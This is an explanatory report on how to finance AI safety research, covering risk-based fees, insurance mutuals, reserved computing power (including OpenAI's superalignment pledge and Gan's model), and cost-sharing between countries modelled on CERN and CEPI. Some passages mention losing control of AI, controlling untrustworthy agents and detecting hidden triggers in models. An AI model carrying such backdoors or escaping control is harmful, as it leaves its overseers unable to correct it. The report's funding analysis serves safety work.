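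But the calculation counts only the benefits to contributors. Suppose another dollar of research is worth 10 cents to each of five developers and $1.20 to the public, as in the second stage of the deception test. If all five contribute equally, an additional dollar from each adds $5 to the project. That $5 is worth only 50 cents to each developer, so none will give the extra dollar, even though each dollar of research is worth $1.70 to everyone together.

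Trout's solution is the risk-based fee. Developers gain from supporting research that protects the public if it lowers their fees by the right amount. The two halves of the plan therefore depend on each other, and a fee that understates the risk would lead developers to support too little research.

#### How collusion breaks the formula

A developer with £4 million could send it through four apparently separate companies, each giving £1 million, and the project would receive £16 million. If it used forty companies giving £100,000 each, the project would receive £160 million. The total rises with the number of apparent donors even when the money comes from one source, so the government must know who is really paying.

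That is fairly easy when the contributors are a handful of large companies, but so few companies can also easily agree to fund each other's projects. Suppose five developers each have a project that benefits nobody else, such as making their own product run faster. If each spends £5 million on its own project, the government adds nothing. If each instead gives £1 million to each of the five projects, every project receives £25 million. The developers have still spent £25 million in total, but the government has added £100 million.

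Trout recommends defences against collusion and fraud, but he also expects projects to need little vetting because the insurance scheme would set the research agenda. That seems too optimistic, since developers could easily describe product improvements as safety research. An expert panel could reject projects before contributions open, and a fixed budget would limit the government's losses. If the formula called for £100 million and the budget was £20 million, for example, every project could receive a fifth of its top-up. Developers would then contribute less because each pound they gave would attract less government money, so the fixed budget would sacrifice some of the formula's efficiency.

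### When insurers would pay for shared research

A government could also require developers to buy private insurance and leave the insurers to fund research that prevents claims. Trout examines this in a later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He now works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the article.

Competing insurers have little reason to fund shared research. Suppose a $20 million project would reduce the expected claims from each of five developers by $6 million. An insurer that covers one developer would lose $14 million, and its rivals could use the results to offer lower premiums. A single insurer covering all five would save $30 million and should pay for the project. If that insurer were a mutual, which its policyholders own, the developers would keep the savings.

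The nuclear industry offers some support. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant operators set up a mutual insurer and an institute that inspects plants, conducts research and shares good practice. Operators must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the institute's inspections affect their premiums. Since 1975 the law had required operators to cover one another's largest losses, but they paid only after an accident, and this had not led them to create anything similar. Charging in advance therefore seems to encourage safety work more than a promise to pay later, which is another reason to doubt the Windfall Clause. However, the accident itself, rather than the timing of payments, may have prompted the change.

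Compulsory insurance would have this effect only under fairly strict conditions. It should apply to a few frontier developers and to named catastrophic risks, including attacks on infrastructure and the use of biological weapons. Each policy should cover at least about $2 billion, and insurers should need a strong credit rating. Developers should not be able to use a pure captive (an insurer that a company owns to insure only itself), because a captive has no more reason than its owner to fund research that helps competitors.

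Requiring many companies to buy cheap insurance would do much less, because insurers would divide their attention among many customers, exclude the worst risks and wait for claims before working out what to charge.

Private insurers are unlikely to offer $2 billion of cover voluntarily. Trout spoke to insurers and reports that a few might cover up to several hundred million dollars, for a premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Above about $500 million, the market would probably fail. He proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, and threatening to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers don't. At the same rates, $2 billion policies for five developers would cost $600 million to $1 billion a year in total, though rates for policies that large could easily be higher.

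Liability rules also affect an insurer's incentive to support research. If developers are liable only when they fall below normal industry standards, a single insurer may avoid research that would raise those standards, because its customers would become easier to sue. Strict liability, under which developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless, removes that problem.

Insurers would mainly support work that makes their customers' existing products safer, such as better tests for dangerous abilities or ways to control an untrustworthy agent. Trout does not expect them to pay for speculative new ways of building AI. Insurance funding would therefore leave out some of the research that AI companies are also least likely to fund.

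The limit on cover also weakens an insurer's incentive to fund safety research. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. With a $2 billion policy, the insurer's expected claim is only $2 million a year. Research that halved the danger would save the insurer $1 million a year and society an expected $500 million. Even a mutual insurer covering five such developers would have reason to spend only about $5 million a year on research worth $2.5 billion a year to society. Its incentive to prevent a $1 billion accident would match the damage much more closely, because the policy would cover that accident in full.

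## Taking computing power from customers or from capability research

Levies, fees and premiums raise money, but a safety team with money may still be unable to get the chips that a developer wants for its next model. A government could instead require developers to reserve part of their computing power for safety research, or a developer could promise to do so. The developer then has to take that computing power from its customers or from capability research.

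### OpenAI's 20 percent and the call for a third

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team, since dissolved, was supposed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) cited about six people familiar with the team who said it never received the promised share. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total use never came close to 20 percent. OpenAI maintained that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team.

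The pledge's wording made the dispute hard to settle. Quartz reported that one person had told Fortune that OpenAI never made clear whether the team would get 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. The pledge also fixed the amount while OpenAI's total computing power kept growing. If the total doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be 5 percent of the total after two years and 1.25 percent after four. An auditor would have needed OpenAI's total computing power as of July 2023, a yearly schedule and a record of which chips were used for safety work.

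Gan cites a 2024 article in *Science* in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The target applies only to research budgets, so if a developer used 55 percent of its chips for research of all kinds and the rest for customers, a third of the research chips would be about 18 percent of the total. A company could also meet the target mainly by hiring people. Accountants could check the size of the budget, but "ethical use" is broad enough that a company might count part of its legal department's budget towards the target.

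### Minimum shares of computing power

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes legally requiring American developers to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. The numbers are examples, and the group spent less than a week on the proposals. It suggests starting the safety minimum at about 5 percent and raising it once the rules work.

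Auditors with the same access as employees could check the customer share fairly easily, but developers could cheat in at least one obvious way. A developer could sell its model's services to a friendly company, which would use them to produce training data and send the data back. The chips would count as serving a customer while helping to build the next model. AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

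The safety share is harder to police. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and the law requires it to use 25,000 for safety research. It uses 5,000 for work that everyone agrees is safety research and 20,000 to train its chatbot to follow instructions more faithfully. If it relabels that training as safety research, it complies with the law without reassigning any chips. The label isn't clearly false, because such training can serve both safety and capability.

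AI Futures Project would make developers publish the code and results of everything they run on the reserved chips. Auditors would check that the developer had published the work and would not have to judge its purpose. A developer that used the chips for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. The idea is clever, and it would also turn more of the companies' safety research into a public good. But a developer that has to publish its experiments may keep its newest code out of them, and safeguards that work on an old system may fail on a new one. The group would let auditors approve exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's design. Publication also doesn't show that the work was worth doing, so a developer could use up its quota on expensive experiments that help nobody.

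Company records are a poor basis for either kind of check. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026, based on staff's best-effort labels. If research uses roughly two-thirds of the company's chips, that is about 4 percent of its total computing power. The company could then probably meet a 5 percent minimum by relabelling existing work, since it would need only one more percentage point.

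### Gan's model of a developer with three uses for its chips

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether taking extra computing power for safety research from customers or from capability research harms customers less for a given reduction in danger. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. In his model, a single developer starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months. The dangerous period begins when AI can do all of the developer's software engineering and, in the main version of the model, ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. This period lasts 18 months if nobody intervenes.

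Safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger from then on. Half of this knowledge would still accumulate without chips reserved for safety, for example as staff learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of the chips, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning overall by only about a fifth.

When safety research gets more chips, customers either lose some of their current service or wait longer for better models. Slower capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but everyone is exposed for longer to any dangerous models that already exist.

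Taking chips from capability research causes less delay than one might expect. Research speed depends on the square root of the chips used, and the developer's growing stock makes up for some of the loss. In Gan's model, the number of months until the end of the dangerous period is

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ √r)

where r is capability research's new share of chips divided by its original 50 percent. If the developer halves that share, r is 0.5 and the period lasts 22.1 months, a delay of about four months.

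This formula gives a delay of about 15 months for AI Futures Project's minimums, which would cut capability research from 50 to 5 percent of the chips. Gan allows no more than 12 months, because AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. However, the group also assumes that the reserved safety research would advance capability as much as giving capability research another 5 percent of the chips, which brings the delay down to about 10 months. A regulator that kept capability work out of the safety quota might therefore have to set a lower quota to stay within the 12-month limit.

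### Why the answer depends on what happens afterwards

Gan caps customers' losses at 11.5 percent of the service they would have received over the 18 months. If customers give up a constant share of chips, safety research can grow from 5 to 14.8 percent of the chips under this cap, while customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent. He then compares ways to find a little more computing power for safety research.

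When the dangerous period ends, the developer no longer needs chips for capability research. If customers can use all the freed chips, their share rises to 95 percent, so each month of delay deprives them of a month of much better service. If they cannot use more than their original 45 percent, they lose little by waiting. The table rescales Gan's results so that taking the chips from customers scores 100 in each column.

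| Source of the next chips for safety | Danger removed | Customer service lost | Danger removed per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use 95% of chips | 125 | 168 | 74 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use only 45% | 125 | 94 | 133 |

The two sources are equally good if the end of the period would raise the value of customers' service by 34.3 percent. Gan values service by the square root of the computing power behind it, so the break-even share for customers is

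35.2% × 1.343² ≈ 63.5%

Taking computing power from customers now causes a smaller loss than taking it from capability research if customers would eventually use more than 63.5 percent of the chips. This threshold rises with the amount of service customers have to give up, because each further cut hurts them more. Once they have to give up about 30 percent of their service, taking the computing power from capability research causes the smaller loss, even if customers could later use 95 percent of the chips.

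Gan measures service rather than money, so the model says nothing about how much of the cost shareholders would bear.

It is unclear whether customers could use so many chips. Demand for Anthropic's models has exceeded its computing power so far, but the stock in Gan's model grows eightfold in 18 months, so customers with 95 percent of it would have about 17 times as much computing power as they started with. Today's excess demand is weak evidence of demand on that scale. Gan notes that Anthropic warns investors it could end up with equipment poorly suited to its needs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's customers can leave at any time, but it would still have to pay for its computing power.

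### The fall from 75 to 51 percent

Gan also calculates that, with the same limit on lost service, moving a constant share of chips from customers to safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Doing more of the safety research early lowers it to 51 percent. In that plan, safety research starts with over a third of the chips and returns to 5 percent about halfway through the rise in capability. Early research works better because its findings protect people for longer and because customers lose less when the models they use are weaker. Taking chips from capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

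If the starting probability is 25 percent, the best of these customer-funded plans lowers it to 14 percent. This is the same result on a different scale. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a number H, and the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H)

H is 1.39 when the probability is 75 percent and 0.29 when it is 25 percent. The plan cuts H by about 49 percent in both cases.

The size of the cut depends largely on the risks Gan assumes, so none of this is a forecast. The 75 percent risk comes from AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" and guessed that good regulation could reduce it to 40 percent. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues. In effect, this assumes that one more year of safety research at its usual share of chips would remove 63 percent of H.

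Nobody has measured how much danger a year of safety research removes. If the pause lowered the probability only to 50 percent, the best plan that takes chips from customers would leave a 58 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 51 percent. Gan also tests a case in which the underlying danger is the same but safety research is only a quarter as productive. The developer then starts with a 98 percent chance of catastrophe, and a constant transfer of chips from customers lowers it only to 97 percent. The model therefore shows how a given belief about safety research should affect the division of chips, but it is not independent evidence for that belief.

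### When a developer already spends most of its compute on research

Taking chips from capability research does less harm, relative to taking them from customers, when a developer uses more of its chips for that research. Taking one percentage point from a 50 percent share removes a fiftieth of the research chips, while taking it from a 65 percent share removes a sixty-fifth, so the delay is shorter. Customers also have fewer chips to begin with, so losing each one hurts them more. Gan finds that above a research share of 64 percent, taking chips from capability research does less harm however much computing power customers could use later. Below 42 percent, taking them from customers does less harm even if customers could never use more than their original share.

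He argues that Anthropic is above the upper limit. According to the accounts it published before its planned stock market listing, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* both give a total of $8.95 billion. The table shows the breakdown from Tom's Hardware.

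| Anthropic's computing costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02bn | $2.38bn | 27% |
| Serving free users, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn | 66% |
| Total | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | 100% |

The 73 percent is correct, but it includes free users, who also lose service when the company moves chips elsewhere. Without them, the figure falls to 66 percent, barely above Gan's limit. That 66 percent still includes safety research and any computing Anthropic's staff use for ordinary office work. If safety research is 6 percent of that, capability research and office work together come to about 62 percent, just below the limit.

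Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be below 64 percent. It could also be higher, since the 66 percent is a minimum and dollars are only a rough measure of chips. The accounts show that Anthropic is close to the point where the answer changes, but not which side it is on.

A rule based on one year's accounts could also go out of date quickly. Training, research and internal use accounted for only about half of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2025. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI's share for research and development moved the other way, falling from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025, but he keeps the starting shares fixed for all 18 months.

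Evidence on prices somewhat supports taking chips from capability research. Gan cites a study which found that cutting the price of language models by 1 percent raises use by only slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. By his reasoning, this means the value of additional service diminishes much faster than his square root implies. Customers would lose a lot from further cuts in service now and gain little from a large increase in chips later, so taking chips from capability research would sacrifice less value, even for a developer with the original 50 percent share. Customers may respond more strongly over several years, though, as they find new uses for the models.

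### Rivals and leaks

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and says he checked all the output himself. He models one developer that obeys the regulator and has no aims of its own. The model represents competitors only through the 12-month limit on delay. Real competitors might speed up if they saw a chance to take the lead, or slow down if the same rule applied to them.

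Competition could easily change whether a developer takes computing power from customers or from capability research. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI. A company that believes this will protect capability research and take computing power from customers whenever it can. Still, The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, so developers sometimes give up research time voluntarily.

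Gan also tests what happens when the regulator has to choose fixed shares before knowing how safety research works. It hardly matters if the regulator doesn't know how productive the research is, because nearly the same division of chips is best either way. But if the regulator doesn't know whether the research also advances capability, the probability of catastrophe can be up to 5.9 percentage points higher than with an informed choice. A regulator would therefore benefit more from good records of how much safety researchers' experiments advance capability than from a better estimate of how much danger they remove. Anthropic doesn't yet plan its computing power in that much detail. It told investors that it assesses its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

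## Dividing the cost between countries

A government can tax its own developers or make them reserve chips for safety research, but it cannot make another country do the same. Countries can therefore share the cost only by agreement, and any of them can refuse to join or leave later.

The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), explains that some shared goods are much easier to pay for than others because countries' efforts combine in different ways. The outcome can depend on the best single effort, the total of everyone's efforts, or the weakest effort. Polio involves more than one of these. An American charity paid for the research behind both polio vaccines, which the whole world uses, but eradicating the disease requires every country to succeed.

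### A method, a set of evaluations and a safeguard

Suppose that for $200 million a laboratory could discover a reliable way to find hidden triggers in AI models. The method would be worth $500 million to the United States and $700 million to everyone else. The United States would gain a net $300 million even if it paid the full cost, so it has reason to fund the research alone, like the large developer in the earlier example. In fairness, other countries might owe a share of the cost, but the research wouldn't depend on their money.

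If the method were worth only $150 million to the United States, two or three countries would have to pay for it together. Barrett thinks they probably would, as long as they could coordinate. Funding is harder to arrange when a problem mainly affects poor countries. He cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10 percent of research funds went to the 90 percent of the disease burden that fell on the world's poorest people. Funders could similarly neglect safeguards that fail mainly in languages few rich customers speak.

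In *Friendly AI as a global public good*, Grace (2016) applies Barrett's categories to a future in which governments lead AI development. She classes the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent system as a best-effort good, and expects governments to make a substantial effort to solve it if they are not racing each other. In a race, a country might skip the research to save time, or might keep the results from its rivals.

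The value of a shared set of evaluations depends on the total number built, whichever countries build them. Suppose each evaluation costs $3 million to build and the nth is worth $6 million ÷ n to each of 20 countries, so the first is worth $6 million, the second $3 million and the third $2 million. A country acting alone would build at most two. Once one country had built two, the others would build none, because the third would be worth less to each of them than it cost. Together the 20 countries should build 40, because the fortieth is worth $150,000 to each of them, or $3 million in total.

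If the countries split the cost of all 40 equally, each pays $6 million and gets about $25.7 million in benefit. But if one country left, the other 19 would still have reason to build 38, and the country that left would get about $25.4 million in benefit without paying. Free riding is therefore the main obstacle, and every country that can afford to contribute should do so under an agreed formula.

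A safeguard can instead depend on the weakest participant. If four developers stop their models from helping people design pathogens and a fifth does not, an attacker will use the fifth model. Spending another $100 million on the four protected models would not stop that attacker, while spending $10 million on the fifth might protect everyone. Ordinary free riding is less of a problem here, because the fifth developer is not protected either unless it takes part.

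Who should pay depends on why the fifth developer has no safeguard. If it lacks money or expertise, other countries should help to pay. If it ignores the safeguard because customers prefer an unrestricted model, paying it to comply would reward recklessness and might encourage other developers to demand payment too. Its government should instead make it comply at the developer's expense.

| Safety good | What counts | Who should pay | Main obstacle |
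|---|---|---|---|
| Method that one laboratory can discover | Best single effort | The country that gains most, or a few together | Secrecy, or no country gaining enough |
| Shared body of evaluations | Total effort | Every country that can afford it | Free riding |
| Safeguard that every developer must use | Weakest participant | The developer, with outside help if it cannot afford it | A developer that cannot or will not comply |

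Smallpox eradication shows that even an excellent bargain can be hard to finance. International aid for the campaign was about $98 million, and eradication saved the United States alone about $150 million a year. The United States could have paid all the aid and recovered the money within a year. Yet only about a third of the aid was compulsory, and voluntary contributions came in slowly even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa. Barrett suspects that governments didn't understand how much they stood to gain. Estimates of the benefits of AI safety research are far less certain, so the case for funding it is harder to make.

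### How countries have shared research costs

#### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Donors to the $1.5 billion advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines each decided how much to offer, with no formula for dividing the total. According to Gavi's *An Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2008), Italy pledged $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each. Italy supplied 42 percent of the total, while the United States, Germany, France and Japan supplied none.

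Gavi explains that donors paid the World Bank on a fixed schedule or on request, and the Bank then paid Gavi. Vaccine makers could therefore rely on the Bank's binding offer instead of six separate promises from donors. This mattered because there was little to withhold from a donor that paid late, since the vaccines were for children in other countries.

#### CEPI

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. Norway, India, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the World Economic Forum founded it, and over 30 governments have since contributed, according to CEPI. It relies on voluntary pledges. The news outlet Devex listed pledges totaling about $1.3 billion for CEPI's 2022 fundraising round, including $300 million from Japan, $211 million from Britain and $150 million from the United States. CEPI also had $236 million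 left over from its work on Covid-19.

Norway pledged $111 million and Germany $87 million, although Germany's national income is several times larger. Several earlier donors pledged nothing. A coalition that depends on voluntary pledges has to find other donors or do less when earlier ones don't pledge.

CEPI needs $3.6 billion for its new strategy, but two announcements of funding for it are poor measures of new money. The $1.1 billion CEPI had secured by February 2026 included money carried over from earlier funding, according to Devex. The European Union later committed €73.7 million for 2026 and 2027, which CEPI says keeps the EU's yearly funding at its current level.

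#### CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a formula. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), contributions follow net national income, averaged over three years:

member's share = its national income ÷ all members' national income

CERN's council, on which every member has one vote, can cap any member's share and reduce the contribution of a country with special difficulties, such as low income per person. The 25 members' contributions for 2026 total 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Germany pays 20.4 percent (252 million francs), Britain 15.1 percent, France 13.0 percent, Italy 9.6 percent and Estonia 0.17 percent (about 2 million francs). Germany pays CERN about eight times as much as Norway does, but Norway pledged more than Germany to CEPI.

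A CERN member loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined, although the council can still let it vote if the failure to pay was beyond its control. A member can leave with about a year's notice. Yugoslavia did so in 1961 after struggling to pay, according to CERN's *Yugoslavia quits*. CERN's *Spain quits* reports that CERN cut Spain's contributions by 50, 35 and 20 percent in 1964, 1965 and 1966, but refused a request for another reduction from 1967. Spain left at the end of 1968 and, according to CERN's *Member states*, rejoined in 1983.

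Ukraine, an associate member, has received more help since the Russian invasion. The council waived Ukraine's whole contribution for the fourth year in a row and divided the shortfall among the full members in proportion to their shares (CERN, 2026). That was easy because Ukraine owed only about 1 million francs. If Germany stopped paying, the other members' contributions would have to rise by about 26 percent to replace Germany's share.

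A formula gives members a starting point for settling disputes, and it means CERN does not have to ask for new pledges every few years. This makes CERN's method the best of the three for a permanent laboratory, and probably for a shared body of evaluations too.

### An international AI safety project

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and on ITER, an international nuclear fusion experiment. The project would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power, engineers and, through agreements with developers, access to advanced models. Governments could run it with companies and non-profit organisations. Because countries disagree about the risks of AI, Ho and colleagues expect the United States, Britain, developers and civil society groups to start it, and other countries to join later.

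They don't propose a budget or a way to divide the cost. They are also unsure whether the project would be the best way to do the research, partly because it could draw safety researchers away from the companies whose systems need them most, though joint appointments might help prevent this.

Secrecy is a harder problem. CERN can share its work widely because its Convention rules out military research and requires it to make its results available. But researchers at a safety project might be able to copy a model's weights or learn how to build a rival. Several of the 11 people who wrote the proposal worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and they warn that developers may not grant enough access.

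Proposed precautions include limiting which countries can join, dividing up sensitive information and using older models for some interpretability research. Many evaluations would need only outside access through a company's ordinary interface. These precautions are sensible, but limiting membership leaves fewer countries to share the cost.

Rivalry between countries could make the project less useful even if it were well funded. A country outside the project might distrust its findings or refuse to adopt safeguards designed by a rival. If the success of those safeguards depends on the weakest participant, an excellent laboratory run by a few allies would not be enough. Ho and colleagues propose publishing safety findings for everyone and letting members own or cheaply license commercially valuable discoveries. This would give countries a reason to join while leaving safety methods available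 to non-members. However, some discoveries will be valuable for both safety and profit, and members would have to decide which rule applied.

Another worry is that the largest payer will take control. CERN's voting rule offers some protection, since its four largest contributors pay 58 percent of the budget but have only four of the 25 votes. A very large contributor can still threaten to withhold its money. Barrett describes how the United States did this at the United Nations and got its share of the regular budget cut from 25 to 22 percent.

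A cap on each country's share would make the project less dependent on one country, but the other members would pay more. If the largest member had 45 percent of the combined income and the cap were 25 percent, the others would pay 75 percent of the budget instead of 55 percent, so their bills would rise by more than a third. A government that could block access to its companies' models would still have great influence over the project, whatever it paid.

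### What countries without a frontier developer owe

Most countries host no frontier developer but would suffer from a global AI disaster. They collect little tax from the leading companies and have little power over how those companies train their models. They would owe almost nothing if countries paid according to the risk they create, but the richer ones would owe a lot if payment depended on benefit from the research or ability to pay.

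One compromise is the formula the United Nations uses to fund peacekeeping. The five permanent members of the Security Council pay about 22 percent more than their ordinary share because they have special responsibility for peace and any of them can block a mission. Developing countries pay less than their ordinary share. Suppose the countries that host frontier developers have 60 percent of the combined income of all the countries funding a safety project, and the cost is first divided by income. A 22 percent surcharge would raise the host countries' share of the cost from 60 to 73.2 percent and lower the other countries' share from 40 to 26.8 percent, a cut of a third.

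It seems fair for rich countries that host no developer to pay too, provided they can use the results and get a vote on research that affects their safety. Poor countries shouldn't have to pay, and where a safeguard needs their cooperation, richer countries should cover the cost. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is a useful precedent. When its members amended it in 1990, industrial countries agreed to pay the additional costs that developing countries faced in complying. By the time Barrett wrote, their fund had raised $1.6 billion, and non-payment had not been a substantial problem.

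Every country also has a duty to the others not to offer a refuge from safety rules, and meeting that duty may cost very little. Fishing boats can escape an international quota by registering in a country that has not accepted it. An AI developer could likewise escape safety rules by moving to a country that has none. A country that welcomed such a developer would put everyone at risk, even if it had paid its full share of the research.

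### Pledges that bind only if others join

A government may be willing to pay its share but fear that others won't, and that its money will be wasted on an unfinished project. An assurance contract removes this fear by making each pledge binding only if enough others join. CERN's Convention, for example, took effect only after ratification by seven countries, including the host, Switzerland, that were together responsible for at least 75 percent of the contributions.

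Suppose ten countries would each gain $90 million from an evaluation centre that costs $600 million. The countries that sign split the cost equally, but nobody pays unless a threshold number of countries sign. The table shows what happens if exactly that number sign.

| Countries needed | Cost to each signatory | Net gain to each signatory | Gain to each country that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $60m | $30m | None refuse |
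| 8 | $75m | $15m | $90m |
| 7 | $86m | $4m | $90m |
| 6 | $100m | Loss of $10m | $90m |

If all ten countries have to sign, one that refuses gives up its own $30 million gain, so each has good reason to join. But one stubborn government, or a change of government at the wrong moment, can stop the project. A threshold of eight allows for two refusals, but every country would then prefer to be one of the two that get $90 million without paying. Assurance contracts remove the fear of wasting money, but they remove the temptation to free ride only when every country has to sign.

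CERN partly solves the problem of countries waiting for others to pay by charging those that join late for some of what the laboratory has already built, which reduces the other members' contributions. It can charge them because it can withhold some benefits from non-members. A country could use an AI safety project's published evaluations without joining, but the project could reserve other benefits for members, such as computing time or a say in what it studies next.

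The Montreal Protocol added a penalty for staying out: members restricted trade with non-members in the chemicals it covered. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world use of those chemicals, had ratified it. Once most countries had joined, those outside lost access to most of the market. An agreement on Atlantic tuna made a similar threat, but the threat had limited influence because the agreement had only about 35 members, which left plenty of other buyers for the fish.

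Barrett attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its design. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, agrees that the design helped but adds that the banned chemicals had fairly cheap substitutes. An American government analysis supports this caution, as it estimated that halving emissions would have brought the United States benefits worth 65 times the cost even if no other country acted. An AI treaty might ask countries to give up much more, for a benefit nobody can estimate as confidently.

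Ho and colleagues discuss similar pressure for safety standards. Members could give one another access to AI technology or computing power, or refuse to import AI from countries without certification. This pressure would be strongest if the countries that supply chips and those that buy most AI services all took part. It would also work better for safeguards that every developer must use than for research, because inspectors can more easily check whether a country enforces a rule than whether it has paid for enough useful science.

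### Pledges and payments since 2025

Governments have begun to pool money for AI safety research, but an announced total can combine several kinds of promise. The Alignment Project's £27 million, for example, includes non-government money, and Canada's contribution to it is a maximum, so Canada may pay less. The fund's grant awards also don't show how much money researchers have received.

CERN's members owe their laboratory more than £27 million every two weeks.
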